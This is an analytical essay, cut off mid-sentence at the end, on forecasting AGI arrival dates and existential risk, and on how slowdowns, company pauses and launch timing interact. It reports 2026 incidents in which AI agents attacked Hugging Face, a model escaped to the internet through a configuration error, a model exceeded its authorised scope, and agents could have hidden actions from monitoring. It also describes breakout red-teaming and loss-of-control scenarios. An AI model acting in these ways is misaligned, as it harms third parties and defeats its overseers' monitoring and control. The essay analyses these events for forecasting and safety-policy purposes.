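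People can learn from past mistakes in forecasting the weather before they try to predict one another's forecasts, but they get no such feedback on human extinction. The success of the 2021 experiment is therefore only weak support for using the method on forecasts for 2100, as the 2022 tournament did. That tournament asked participants both for their own forecasts and for predictions of other people's, so a worried participant could give 20% as their own forecast and still predict that others would say 1%. However, the prize for accuracy on these questions depended only on how well participants predicted other people's forecasts.

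### Timelines that assume survival

Some timeline questions also don't count AGI as having arrived if it kills everyone soon afterwards. LEAP asked whether most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which requires them to survive long enough to agree. A panellist who expected AGI to arrive in 2035 and kill everyone within weeks should therefore count that future as a "no".

The need for a surviving panel can change the forecast date as well as the probability. Suppose a panellist gives AGI a 45% chance of arriving before 2050 and a 45% chance of arriving between 2050 and 2100. She thinks an early arrival would have a one-in-five chance of killing everyone before the panel could vote, and a later one would have no chance of doing so. Her answer to LEAP's first question should then be 36% + 45% = 81%, not 90%. If the panel does agree that AGI has arrived, the chance that it arrived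 before 2050 is 36/81, or about 44%, so her belief that an early arrival is dangerous moves the median year she reports to after 2050.

The effect on LEAP's published medians is probably small. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave only a 10% chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100, and a catastrophe of that size could still leave enough people alive to hold a vote. The effect matters much more for the minority who expect AGI to arrive soon and kill everyone, because their answers could make them look sceptical about AGI.

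The LEAP definition also requires AGI to be commercially available. If a company secretly used a superhuman system for its own research, or a government took it over, the system would not count as AGI until someone sold access to it. The danger could therefore begin before the official date of AGI. According to Astral Codex Ten, the 2022 tournament would count AGI as having arrived when Nick Bostrom said it had, which assumes he would be alive to say so.

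### What separate forecasts leave out

The same facts affect both when AGI arrives and how dangerous it is. If AI research turns out to be easy to automate, AGI will probably arrive sooner, the takeoff will probably be faster and safety researchers will have less time. A forecaster's median date and overall risk estimate, taken together, can therefore describe a future that the forecaster doesn't expect.

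Suppose a forecaster sees three possibilities. She gives a 45% chance to AGI around 2032 with a fast takeoff and a 30% risk of catastrophe, a 10% chance to AGI around 2050 with a 10% risk, and a 45% chance to AGI around 2070 with a slow takeoff and a 2% risk. Her median date is about 2050 and her overall risk is about 15%. Someone who saw only these two numbers might plan for AGI in 2050 with a 15% risk, although the forecaster thinks AGI around then is only 10% likely. Nearly 90% of the risk comes from the earliest date, so most safety work would have to be finished by about 2032, but separate forecasts of timing and risk would not show this.

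Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest joining such questions in a tree. Their example, which uses made-up numbers, begins with a 50% chance that AI scores above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030. If AI does, the chance that world output grows by more than 15% a year by 2045 is 45%, compared with 10% if AI doesn't. The final question is whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070.

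| AI passes the programming test by 2030? | Growth above 15% by 2045? | Probability of this branch | Risk of existential catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 22.5% | 20% |
| Yes | No | 27.5% | 8% |
| No | Yes | 5% | 5% |
| No | No | 45% | 1% |

The overall risk in this example is 7.4%, but it is 13.4% if AI passes the programming test and 1.4% if it fails. Forecasters would know the test result by 2030 and could change their estimates then. The tree is useful only if the early questions affect the later ones. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock contrast it with a tree whose first question is whether the Red Sox will win the World Series, since the answer would not change anyone's estimate of the danger from AI.

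A tree of conditional questions takes much more work than two separate questions, and forecasters have to judge futures they find hard to imagine. Like other conditional forecasts, it also doesn't show what causes the danger. A forecaster who thought masks saved lives might still predict more COVID deaths with a mask mandate than without one, because governments were most likely to impose mandates where many people were dying. Karger, Monrad and colleagues therefore suggest asking what would happen if a government imposed the mandate immediately and everything else stayed the same. Forecasters could ask about AI policies in the same way.

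Separate questions can also miss what people disagree about most. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the 2022 tournament, complained that it spread the discussion across 59 questions. In comments that Astral Codex Ten reprinted, he said he would rather have focused on a few, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability, which is partly about dates and partly about risk.

### Interest rates as a joint forecast

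Financial markets might already combine timelines and risk. The essay *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues from bond prices that investors who expected transformative AI soon would push up real interest rates (interest rates after inflation), whether they expected AI to make them rich or to kill them. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors collectively know.

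If people expect to be much richer in ten years, an extra dollar will be worth less to them then than it is now. They want to borrow and spend today, so lenders can charge more. If people expect to be dead in ten years, they have little reason to save, and borrowers again have to offer more to attract money. Maya's loan from Tom worked in the same way. A standard simplified equation for the real interest rate includes both effects:

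r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the interest rate, not the returns to research effort. ρ (rho) is people's ordinary impatience, δ (delta) is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and nobody fears extinction, the interest rate is 3%. It rises to 11% if people expect growth of 10% instead, or if they expect growth to stay at 2% but see an 8% chance of extinction each year.

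Bonds of different lengths could also show when investors expect the change. If they were sure that rates would jump to 11% in 20 years, a ten-year bond would still pay 3%, but a 30-year bond would average about 5.7% a year. Real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues wrote their essay, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

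Even if the argument works, a high interest rate could reflect expectations of either great wealth or doom. A low rate would be more informative because it would count against both, but several objections make even a low rate hard to interpret.

A family that fears a disaster might save more rather than spend more, because its savings would matter most if it survived in a damaged economy. Uncertainty about future income has a similar effect. Both would push interest rates down.

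Another, from the economics blog post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), is that economic growth can take different forms. If growth means having ten times as much of today's goods, people have little reason to save for it. But if it brings a very expensive treatment that adds 20 years of healthy life, people might save as much as they could to afford it.

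The economist Caleb Maresca has built models that give opposite predictions for interest rates. In Maresca (2025), households race to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, which could raise interest rates well before any breakthrough. His newer model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), allows for differences between investors. In its main calculations, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. If this is right, investors could expect an enormous transformation while safe long-term bonds showed little sign of it.

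A study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) found that long-term US bond yields, the returns investors get from bonds, typically fell around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model like the equation above, this means investors came to expect less growth, less danger of extinction or both. That would be an odd response to a more capable AI model, unless investors had expected an even better one. In Maresca's newer model, yields could instead have fallen because investors became more confident that AGI was coming.

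## How does the danger change the expected dates?

People who expect AI to be dangerous should account for the danger in their timelines, because companies and governments respond to it. The most direct response is a deliberate slowdown, meaning a pause, limit or delay that companies choose or governments impose. For example, a company might put off training its next system after an AI system causes a serious incident, or after enough people come to fear one.

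Danger can also slow research without anyone deciding to slow it. A company gets less work out of AI systems that do research if it can't trust them, because people have to check their results and other systems have to watch them. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its most capable models would take about 20% as much computing power as the models themselves, according to the Russian magazine Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. With a fixed number of chips, the company could then run about 17% fewer AI researchers. The effect could later reverse, since a company that learned to make its AI reliable could hand over more of its research to it.

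A catastrophe could stop progress, but it changes the date of AGI only if it happens before AGI arrives. For example, a nuclear war in 2028 might destroy the chip factories, as might the collapse after a pandemic designed with the help of a specialised AI system. If AGI arrives in 2030 and kills everyone in 2031, its arrival date is still 2030, although some surveys count AGI only if people survive to confirm it. A catastrophe after AGI can still affect forecasts of transformative AI, because these are often based on economic growth, which the catastrophe could prevent. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2040 and expects explosive growth to follow, with a 10% chance that a catastrophe after AGI prevents it. The chance that AGI arrives by 2040 and explosive growth follows is then 72%.

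Fear can also bring the dates forward. A government that thinks a rival will soon have superintelligence may give its own companies more electricity and chips and regulate them less. The same alarming test result could lead one government to slow down and another to speed up.

### Three competing rates

Statisticians call events that prevent one another competing risks, and they have a standard way to handle them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI research has three possible outcomes, each with a constant yearly rate: companies automate it (a = 0.25), a lasting halt stops it (h = 0.10), or a catastrophe stops it (c = 0.01). A rate of 0.25 a year means that, if none of these has happened yet, the chance of automation in the next month is about 2%.

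If automation were the only possibility, the chance of it within t years would be 1 − e^(−at). That gives 71% within five years and a median of 2.8 years. With all three possibilities, the chance that automation comes first and within t years is

P(t) = a/(a + h + c) × (1 − e^(−(a + h + c)t))

The formula multiplies the share of cases in which automation comes first by the chance that any of the three events has happened by a given date. For five years this gives 0.694 × 0.835, or 58%. The median moves to 3.5 years. The probability never rises above 69%, because a lasting halt comes first in about 28% of cases and a catastrophe in about 3%. Since automation never arrives in about 31% of cases, there is no average date, so a forecaster has to give a median or the chance by a stated year.

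The table shows how the result changes with the inputs.

| Case | Automation rate | Halt rate | Catastrophe rate | Chance within five years | Median (years) | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation only | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 71% | 2.8 | 0% |
| Catastrophe possible | 0.25 | 0 | 0.01 | 70% | 2.8 | 4% |
| Halt also possible | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 58% | 3.5 | 31% |
| Unreliable AI slows research | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 51% | 4.8 | 35% |
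| Fear of a rival speeds research up | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 68% | 2.3 | 24% |

Catastrophe itself hardly affects the dates in this example. A 1% annual risk is frightening, but it lowers the chance of automation within five years by only about one percentage point. People's reactions to the danger matter far more. In the last row, some reactions speed up automation and others slow it down, so the median comes earlier than it would with no danger, while the chance of automation within five years is slightly lower.

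A temporary pause would delay automation but, unlike a lasting halt, wouldn't prevent it. If every company stopped today for exactly one year and then carried on as before, the median would move from 2.8 to 3.8 years, and the chance of automation within five years would fall from 71% to 63%. The risk of a halt and a catastrophe moves the median slightly less, but it lowers the long-run chance of automation to 69%, while the pause leaves it at 100%. If companies kept buying chips during the pause, they might make up some of the lost time afterwards.

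### Where the model fails

The model uses the same halt rate whether AI is one year or thirty years from automating research. In reality, people are more likely to call a halt when automation is close, because that is when AI becomes frightening. The halt rate therefore isn't independent of the rate at which research automation arrives.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI research is easy to automate and a 50% chance that it is hard. If nobody slowed down, companies would automate it in 2028 in the easy case and in 2036 in the hard case. In the easy case, rapid progress alarms governments, and there is a 60% chance that they impose a lasting halt before companies succeed. In the hard case, that chance is only 10%. The probability of automation by 2030 is then 50% × 40%, or 20%. A forecaster who ignored the link between easy automation and a halt would apply the average chance of a halt,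 35%, to the easy case and get about 33%.

This also means that "if nobody slows down" and "in the cases where nobody did" are different conditions. In this example, automation by 2030 is 50% likely under the first condition but only about 31% likely (0.20 divided by 0.65) under the second. The second figure is lower because most of the cases without a halt are those in which AI was advancing too slowly to frighten anyone.

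The two conditions also give different dates in the constant-rate model, but the gap runs in the opposite direction. The median time to automation is 2.8 years if nobody can halt research and no catastrophe is possible. It is 1.9 years among the cases where automation comes first, because slow progress leaves more time for an interruption, so slower cases are more often excluded. A reader who sees a date "assuming no slowdown" therefore needs to know whether the forecaster means that a slowdown is impossible or that one could have happened but didn't.

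### The pauses of 2026

Some AI companies slowed down briefly in 2026 because of the danger. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models that it intended to release, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports. It continued to train and test models on a smaller scale. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

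OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. This time it stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models, then resumed them 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards.

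The repairs may not have been complete. METR and Redwood Research said in October that they had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If serious flaws remain, another incident could cause another pause.

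OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a release costs a company sales, but it doesn't by itself stop the company from training the next model.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it too had delayed a model, putting off pretraining of its next one by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models and pushed back the full internal use of one, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to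 put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains that smaller research projects continue during the delay and will make up some of the lost time. But Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to work on security, monitoring and alignment, and is moving more than 100 other employees. If they stay there, its capability research could remain slower even after the delay ends.

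Outsiders can't easily check any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company decides for itself when the safety work is good enough. However, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. It also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November.

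*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks may be substantial in the race between those companies, but a delay at one company moves the date of automation by no more than that company's lead over its nearest competitor. If Anthropic would have automated its research one month before OpenAI, a six-week delay puts OpenAI first and moves the date by only a month. Even if every company had stopped for six weeks, the chance of automation within five years in the model above would fall by less than one percentage point.

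Anthropic's other new measure could have a more lasting effect. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop completely, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes for argument's sake that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level of capability. The waits would then add up to 12 weeks, compared with 12 to 18 months under Amodei's proposed law. The delay would be shorter than these totals in both cases, because the company could still use its older models for research while it waited.

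### Calls to slow down, and refusals

By the end of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development. Critics accused the signatories of being naive about China, of seeking rules that would favour their own companies, and of asking the government to stop work they could stop themselves, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

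Amodei signed the letter and set out his own plan in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and that democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress and then seek agreement with China and other authoritarian states. He wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He changed his mind because AI was now speeding up its own development and because of the Hugging Face attack. His reasons are good evidence that pressure for a slowdown grows as AI gets closer to automating research.

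Neither of the two most important governments has agreed to a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump rejected one, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. The two governments have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which wouldn't limit AI training.

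In February 2026, competition also led Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic made this change while its own warnings about AI were getting stronger.

The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) lists the abandoned pledge among its complaints. The institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published it on 18 November to publicise a statement signed by the psychologist Steven Pinker, Nobel laureates and co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face, among others. The signatories want to curb Anthropic's political influence and reject what they call its "reckless bid for technological dominance". Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president,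 wants Anthropic to stop automating AI research immediately and push for a law that makes its competitors stop too.

Amodei opposes a full stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls it "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the first argument wouldn't apply to a pause that included every country, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support one. Zvi also says Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build such AI safely.

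The first argument may also overstate what America would lose. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are about six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. They copy published methods and train on the answers of American models, so if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American companies' computing power or their use of AI for research would shrink their lead, but probably not eliminate it. If governments accepted this, fear of China would be a weaker reason to speed up.

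In October, more than two dozen researchers proposed something much closer to the model's lasting halt. Governments would stop the production of chips that can train new frontier models and allow only chips that run existing ones. The pause would last about ten years, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. In a forecast of the next five years, a successful ten-year pause would be no different from a permanent one. So far, though, actual pauses have lasted days or weeks. The events of 2026 suggest that companies will often pause briefly after a scare, but a lasting halt would require governments to change their minds, perhaps after a much worse incident.

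### Would a restricted release slow research?

In the LEAP panel's survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. Experts who expected a later restriction argued that companies' voluntary restraint makes government action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

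Spread evenly over the four and a half years to the end of 2030, a 50% chance is a yearly rate of about 0.15. Using that as the halt rate in the model would be a mistake, because a company that can't release an AI model may still be able to use it to design the next one. The company might even give its research team some of the chips that would have served customers, although losing those customers would leave it with less money for more chips. ChinaTalk also points out that holding back finished models doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, whereas limits on computing power or on automated research do.

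The panel's definition also leaves out some serious interventions. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute decided this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released both models. A secret order to stop a training run wouldn't count either if the company had not yet tried to release the model, even though it would slow research far more.

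### Reading forecasts that assume no slowdown

The AI Futures Project, the group led by Daniel Kokotajlo that published the scenario *AI 2027*, makes some of the most detailed forecasts of automated AI research. In its latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. Roughly, a company with this AI would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasts assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so they describe what happens if companies go about as fast as is technically feasible.

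The group's forecasts have moved a lot in a year. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo put his own prediction at around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is an easier milestone, reached when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

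By August, the group no longer relied only on the length of task that AI can complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers. The group's dates became only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, at that point put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%.

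The larger change in November followed an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which would put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They published quickly and acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion. New evidence about capabilities moved the group's dates by a year or more within 2026, while the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted weeks.

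To turn such a forecast into an expected date, a reader has to account for the chance of a slowdown and how long it would last. Suppose a reader takes the November update to mean a 60% chance (an illustrative figure) of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down. She also thinks that if it would otherwise arrive by then, there is a 30% chance that a slowdown delays it beyond 2027. Her forecast should then be 60% × 70%, or 42%, which moves her median past the end of 2027.

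A forecaster who adjusts her dates for a possible slowdown should use the chance of a slowdown in the cases where AI is advancing fastest, because slowdowns are more likely in those cases. If she thinks a slowdown before the end of 2027 is 20% likely overall but 30% likely in those cases, she should use 30%. She should also be careful about assuming that fear of rivals will speed up AI further, since a forecast that assumes nobody slows down may already assume that companies are racing.

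Short pauses affect a forecast like this one more than they affect the constant-rate model. If the reader's 60% is spread evenly over 2027, an industry-wide delay of six weeks would move about seven percentage points of it into 2028. The same delay would hardly affect her forecast for 2035.

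## Does an earlier arrival mean more danger?

If a six-week delay moves seven percentage points of probability from 2027 into 2028, it makes people safer only if AI is less dangerous when it arrives in 2028. To estimate total risk, a forecaster needs the chance that AGI arrives in each period and the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe if it arrives then. If the chances of arrival are p₁, p₂ and so on, and the risks given arrival are r₁, r₂ and so on, then

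total risk = p₁ × r₁ + p₂ × r₂ + p₃ × r₃ + …

If AGI may never arrive, its chances of arriving across all dates add up to less than 100%, and the remainder adds nothing to the risk from AGI.

Earlier dates raise the total risk only if AGI is more dangerous when it arrives sooner, but they raise the risk of a catastrophe by a given year even if the danger never changes. Suppose two forecasters are sure that AGI will arrive eventually and think it will then have a 20% chance of quickly causing a catastrophe, whatever the date. If one gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040 and the other gives it an 80% chance, their estimates of the risk by 2040 are 6% and 16%, although both put the total risk at 20%. So when someone's estimate of the risk by 2040 goes up, they may have changed their mind only about when AGI will arrive.

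### Risk by date of arrival

In 2022, Eli Lifland, who now helps write the AI Futures Project's forecasts, started an online thread asking how the risk depends on when AGI arrives. He gave rough estimates of the risk for five arrival periods. The table combines these estimates with the probabilities he gave at the time for AGI arriving in each period, and with an illustrative set of probabilities that puts arrival much earlier.

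| Arrival of AGI | Risk if it arrives then | Chance of arrival, 2022 | Adds to total risk | Chance of arrival, earlier dates | Adds to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0.65% | 0% | 0% |
| 2025–2030 | 60% | 8% | 4.8% | 50% | 30% |
| 2030–2040 | 55% | 28% | 15.4% | 30% | 16.5% |
| 2040–2060 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 12% | 6% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 17.1% | 8% | 3.6% |
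| Total | | 100% | 50.45% | 100% | 56.1% |

The chance that AGI arrives by 2030 rises from 9% to 50%, but the total risk rises by less than six percentage points. The risk from AGI that arrives before 2040 more than doubles, from about 21% to 46.5%.

The total moves so little because Lifland thought the date mattered only in some of the futures that go well. He gave a 10% chance that alignment is fairly easy, in which case extra time hardly matters. He gave another 20% to success through hard technical work, where more time would probably help most, although a later arrival might also leave less time to study powerful systems. A final 20% was for success that also relies heavily on governments and companies slowing down. He wasn't sure a later arrival would help in that case, because the companies leading the race by then might not care about alignment.

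Other people's estimates in the thread ranged from 3% to 99% if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2030, and from 2% to 63% if it arrived after 2060. The median fell from about three-quarters to about a third, a much steeper drop than Lifland's. Using the median answers instead of his, the same move to earlier dates raises the total risk from about 49% to about 65%. The thread is a poor guide to expert opinion because it attracted people who were already worried about AI, and at least one of them accidentally voted twice. But it does show that people who agree on the total risk can disagree a lot about how much the date matters.

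The date or speed can make a larger proportional difference to the estimated risk for someone who thinks the danger is low. In the earlier calculation with the LEAP panel's figures, raising the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60% increased the total risk from 3.6% to 6.8%. That nearly doubles the risk, though the rise in percentage points is smaller than in Lifland's example.

Strictly speaking, survey medians shouldn't be put into the formula. For example, three forecasters might put the chance of rapid progress at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance of catastrophe given rapid progress at 10%, 2% and 40%. The medians are 50% and 10%, which multiply to 5%. But multiplying each forecaster's own two answers gives risks of 1%, 1% and 36%, and the median of those is 1%. Survey organisers can avoid this problem by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

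### Is it safer to wait?

Waiting for AGI also means living longer with other dangers, such as nuclear war, that a well-aligned superintelligence might prevent. Stephen McAleese tries to weigh these dangers against the risk from AGI in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). He uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war, builds up for as long as the world remains in a dangerous condition. A step risk comes from a particular event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence.

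McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He assumes that each year of alignment research lowers this chance by about one percentage point, so researchers would solve the problem in about 50 years. For other dangers he uses the estimates in Ord's *The Precipice*. Nuclear war, environmental damage, natural pandemics and natural disasters together add about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year, roughly 300 times less than the research removes. If those were the only other dangers, waiting 1,000 years would add about three percentage points of risk.

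New technologies other than AI are more worrying. McAleese uses Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other man-made threats to get a total risk of about 8% over the century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. He concludes that delaying superintelligence probably reduces total risk if AI is the larger danger, but that hurrying could be better if the other technologies are more dangerous or becoming so.

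However, the case for waiting is stronger on his own figures than this comparison suggests, because the choice depends on how much each risk changes during a year of delay. The 8% risk from other technologies, spread over a century, adds about 0.08 percentage points a year, less than a tenth of the one percentage point that research removes from the AI risk. After 50 years, the risk from AI would be zero and the other technologies would have added about 4%, compared with a 50% risk from launching immediately.

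The weakest assumption is that the risk falls steadily by one percentage point a year. Researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so getting from 2% to 1% might take much longer than getting from 50% to 49%. McAleese expects this to be offset by a growing number of researchers, working on AI that more closely resembles the eventual superintelligence. He also assumes that an aligned superintelligence would remove nearly all other existential risks, but if one government controlled it, a rival might still start a war.

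Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, from 2021, allows for diminishing returns by assuming that research removes the same share of the remaining risk each year. If that share is a, and the background risk of extinction is b a year, the best time to launch is when the risk of launching has fallen to

b / (a + b)

At a launch risk of r, another year of research lowers that risk by a × r. But it also adds a b × (1 − r) chance that humanity dies before a launch that would have gone well. The two amounts are equal at the launch risk given by the formula.

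| Case | Research removes each year (a) | Background risk each year (b) | Launch when risk falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's example | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| McAleese's figures with diminishing returns | 2% | 0.08% | 4% |
| The same, in a more dangerous world | 2% | 1% | 33% |
| A government that fears its own destruction | 10% | 1% | 9% |
| People alive today, counting ordinary deaths | 10% | 2.5% | 20% |

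McAleese's argument for delay still holds with diminishing returns. If the initial risk is 50%, the second row implies that the best wait is nearly 130 years. But if the risk from the other dangers rose to 1% a year, the best wait would fall to about 20 years.

The last two rows show that people can disagree about delay even if they agree about AI. A government that faces a 1% yearly chance of destruction has reason to launch at a 9% risk, even though humanity should wait until the risk is 1%. Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique can increase the danger. If the technique lowered the risk of launching from 12% to 8%, the government might launch immediately instead of waiting.

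The last row follows from Bostrom's decision to consider only people already alive. He assumes that superintelligence could greatly extend their lives, and that they otherwise have 40 years left on average, so about 2.5% of them die each year. Under his own, more detailed model, it's usually best to wait less than ten years, if at all. He finds that people should launch sooner if safety research is very fast, because they don't need to wait long, or very slow, because they gain little by waiting. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival wouldn't count ordinary deaths as part of the background risk, and would wait longer.

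Binder's background risk doesn't depend on how fast technology develops. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) develops Aschenbrenner's argument that faster growth can shorten a dangerous period, and points out that progress can also bring protective technologies. The argument applies best when all technologies speed up together, which might not happen with automated AI research.

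### Delay helps only if safety research works

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the same distinction to the takeoff itself. In Gan's model, an AI company faces a state risk from operating its current AI and a step risk from training a more capable one. If the company merely slows down, it takes the same steps but spends more months operating dangerous systems, so the total risk goes up. Delay reduces the total risk only if safety research makes the later systems safe enough to compensate.

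In Gan's main scenario, based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of control. The rules limit the risk each month. They also limit the takeoff to 30 months, because a rival would catch up if it took longer. Without better safeguards, the final system would be 57 times as dangerous as the monthly limit allows, so safety researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. This would take them about 17 months with all the company's computing power. If their work were half as productive, it would take about 34 months, and the company couldn't meet both limits.

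The company can also choose when to do the safety work. In one plan, it first devotes all its computing power to safety, then develops AI along the original path. Its computing power quadruples each year, so after a 12-month delay it needs only an eighth of that power for capability research instead of half. It can use the rest to continue the safety work. A version of this plan reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years.

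Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of losing control, so the 8% isn't a forecast. Gan also assumes that what researchers learn from weaker systems still protects people from stronger ones, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

### Late arrival and deliberate delay

Even if AGI would be safer in 2045 than in 2030, governments might not make it equally safe by delaying it from 2030 to 2045. AGI might arrive late because it is hard to build. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that takeoff would probably be slower too in that case. That would give people more time to use weaker, trusted AI systems to supervise stronger ones. But if AGI was easy to build and governments only delayed it, it would still be easy to improve once the delay ended.

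In a comment on elifland's thread, Kokotajlo wrote that his estimates of the risk from AGI arriving after 2040 were higher than he had expected. He reasoned that AGI might arrive as late as 2042 because it was hard to build, or because a frightening accident had led to a 15-year ban, which ended when North Korea built AGI. AI would be cheaper to make by then, and the stock of unused computing power (the hardware overhang) would make the takeoff faster.

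A ban that fails in this way can increase the total risk even while late arrivals continue to look safer than early ones. Suppose AGI has an equal chance of being easy or hard to build. If nobody intervenes, it arrives in 2030 with a 30% risk in the easy case and in 2050 with a 10% risk in the hard case, so the total risk is 20%. Now suppose that in 30% of the easy cases a ban holds until 2050, when a secret project breaks it and the risk is 40%. The risk given arrival in 2050 becomes

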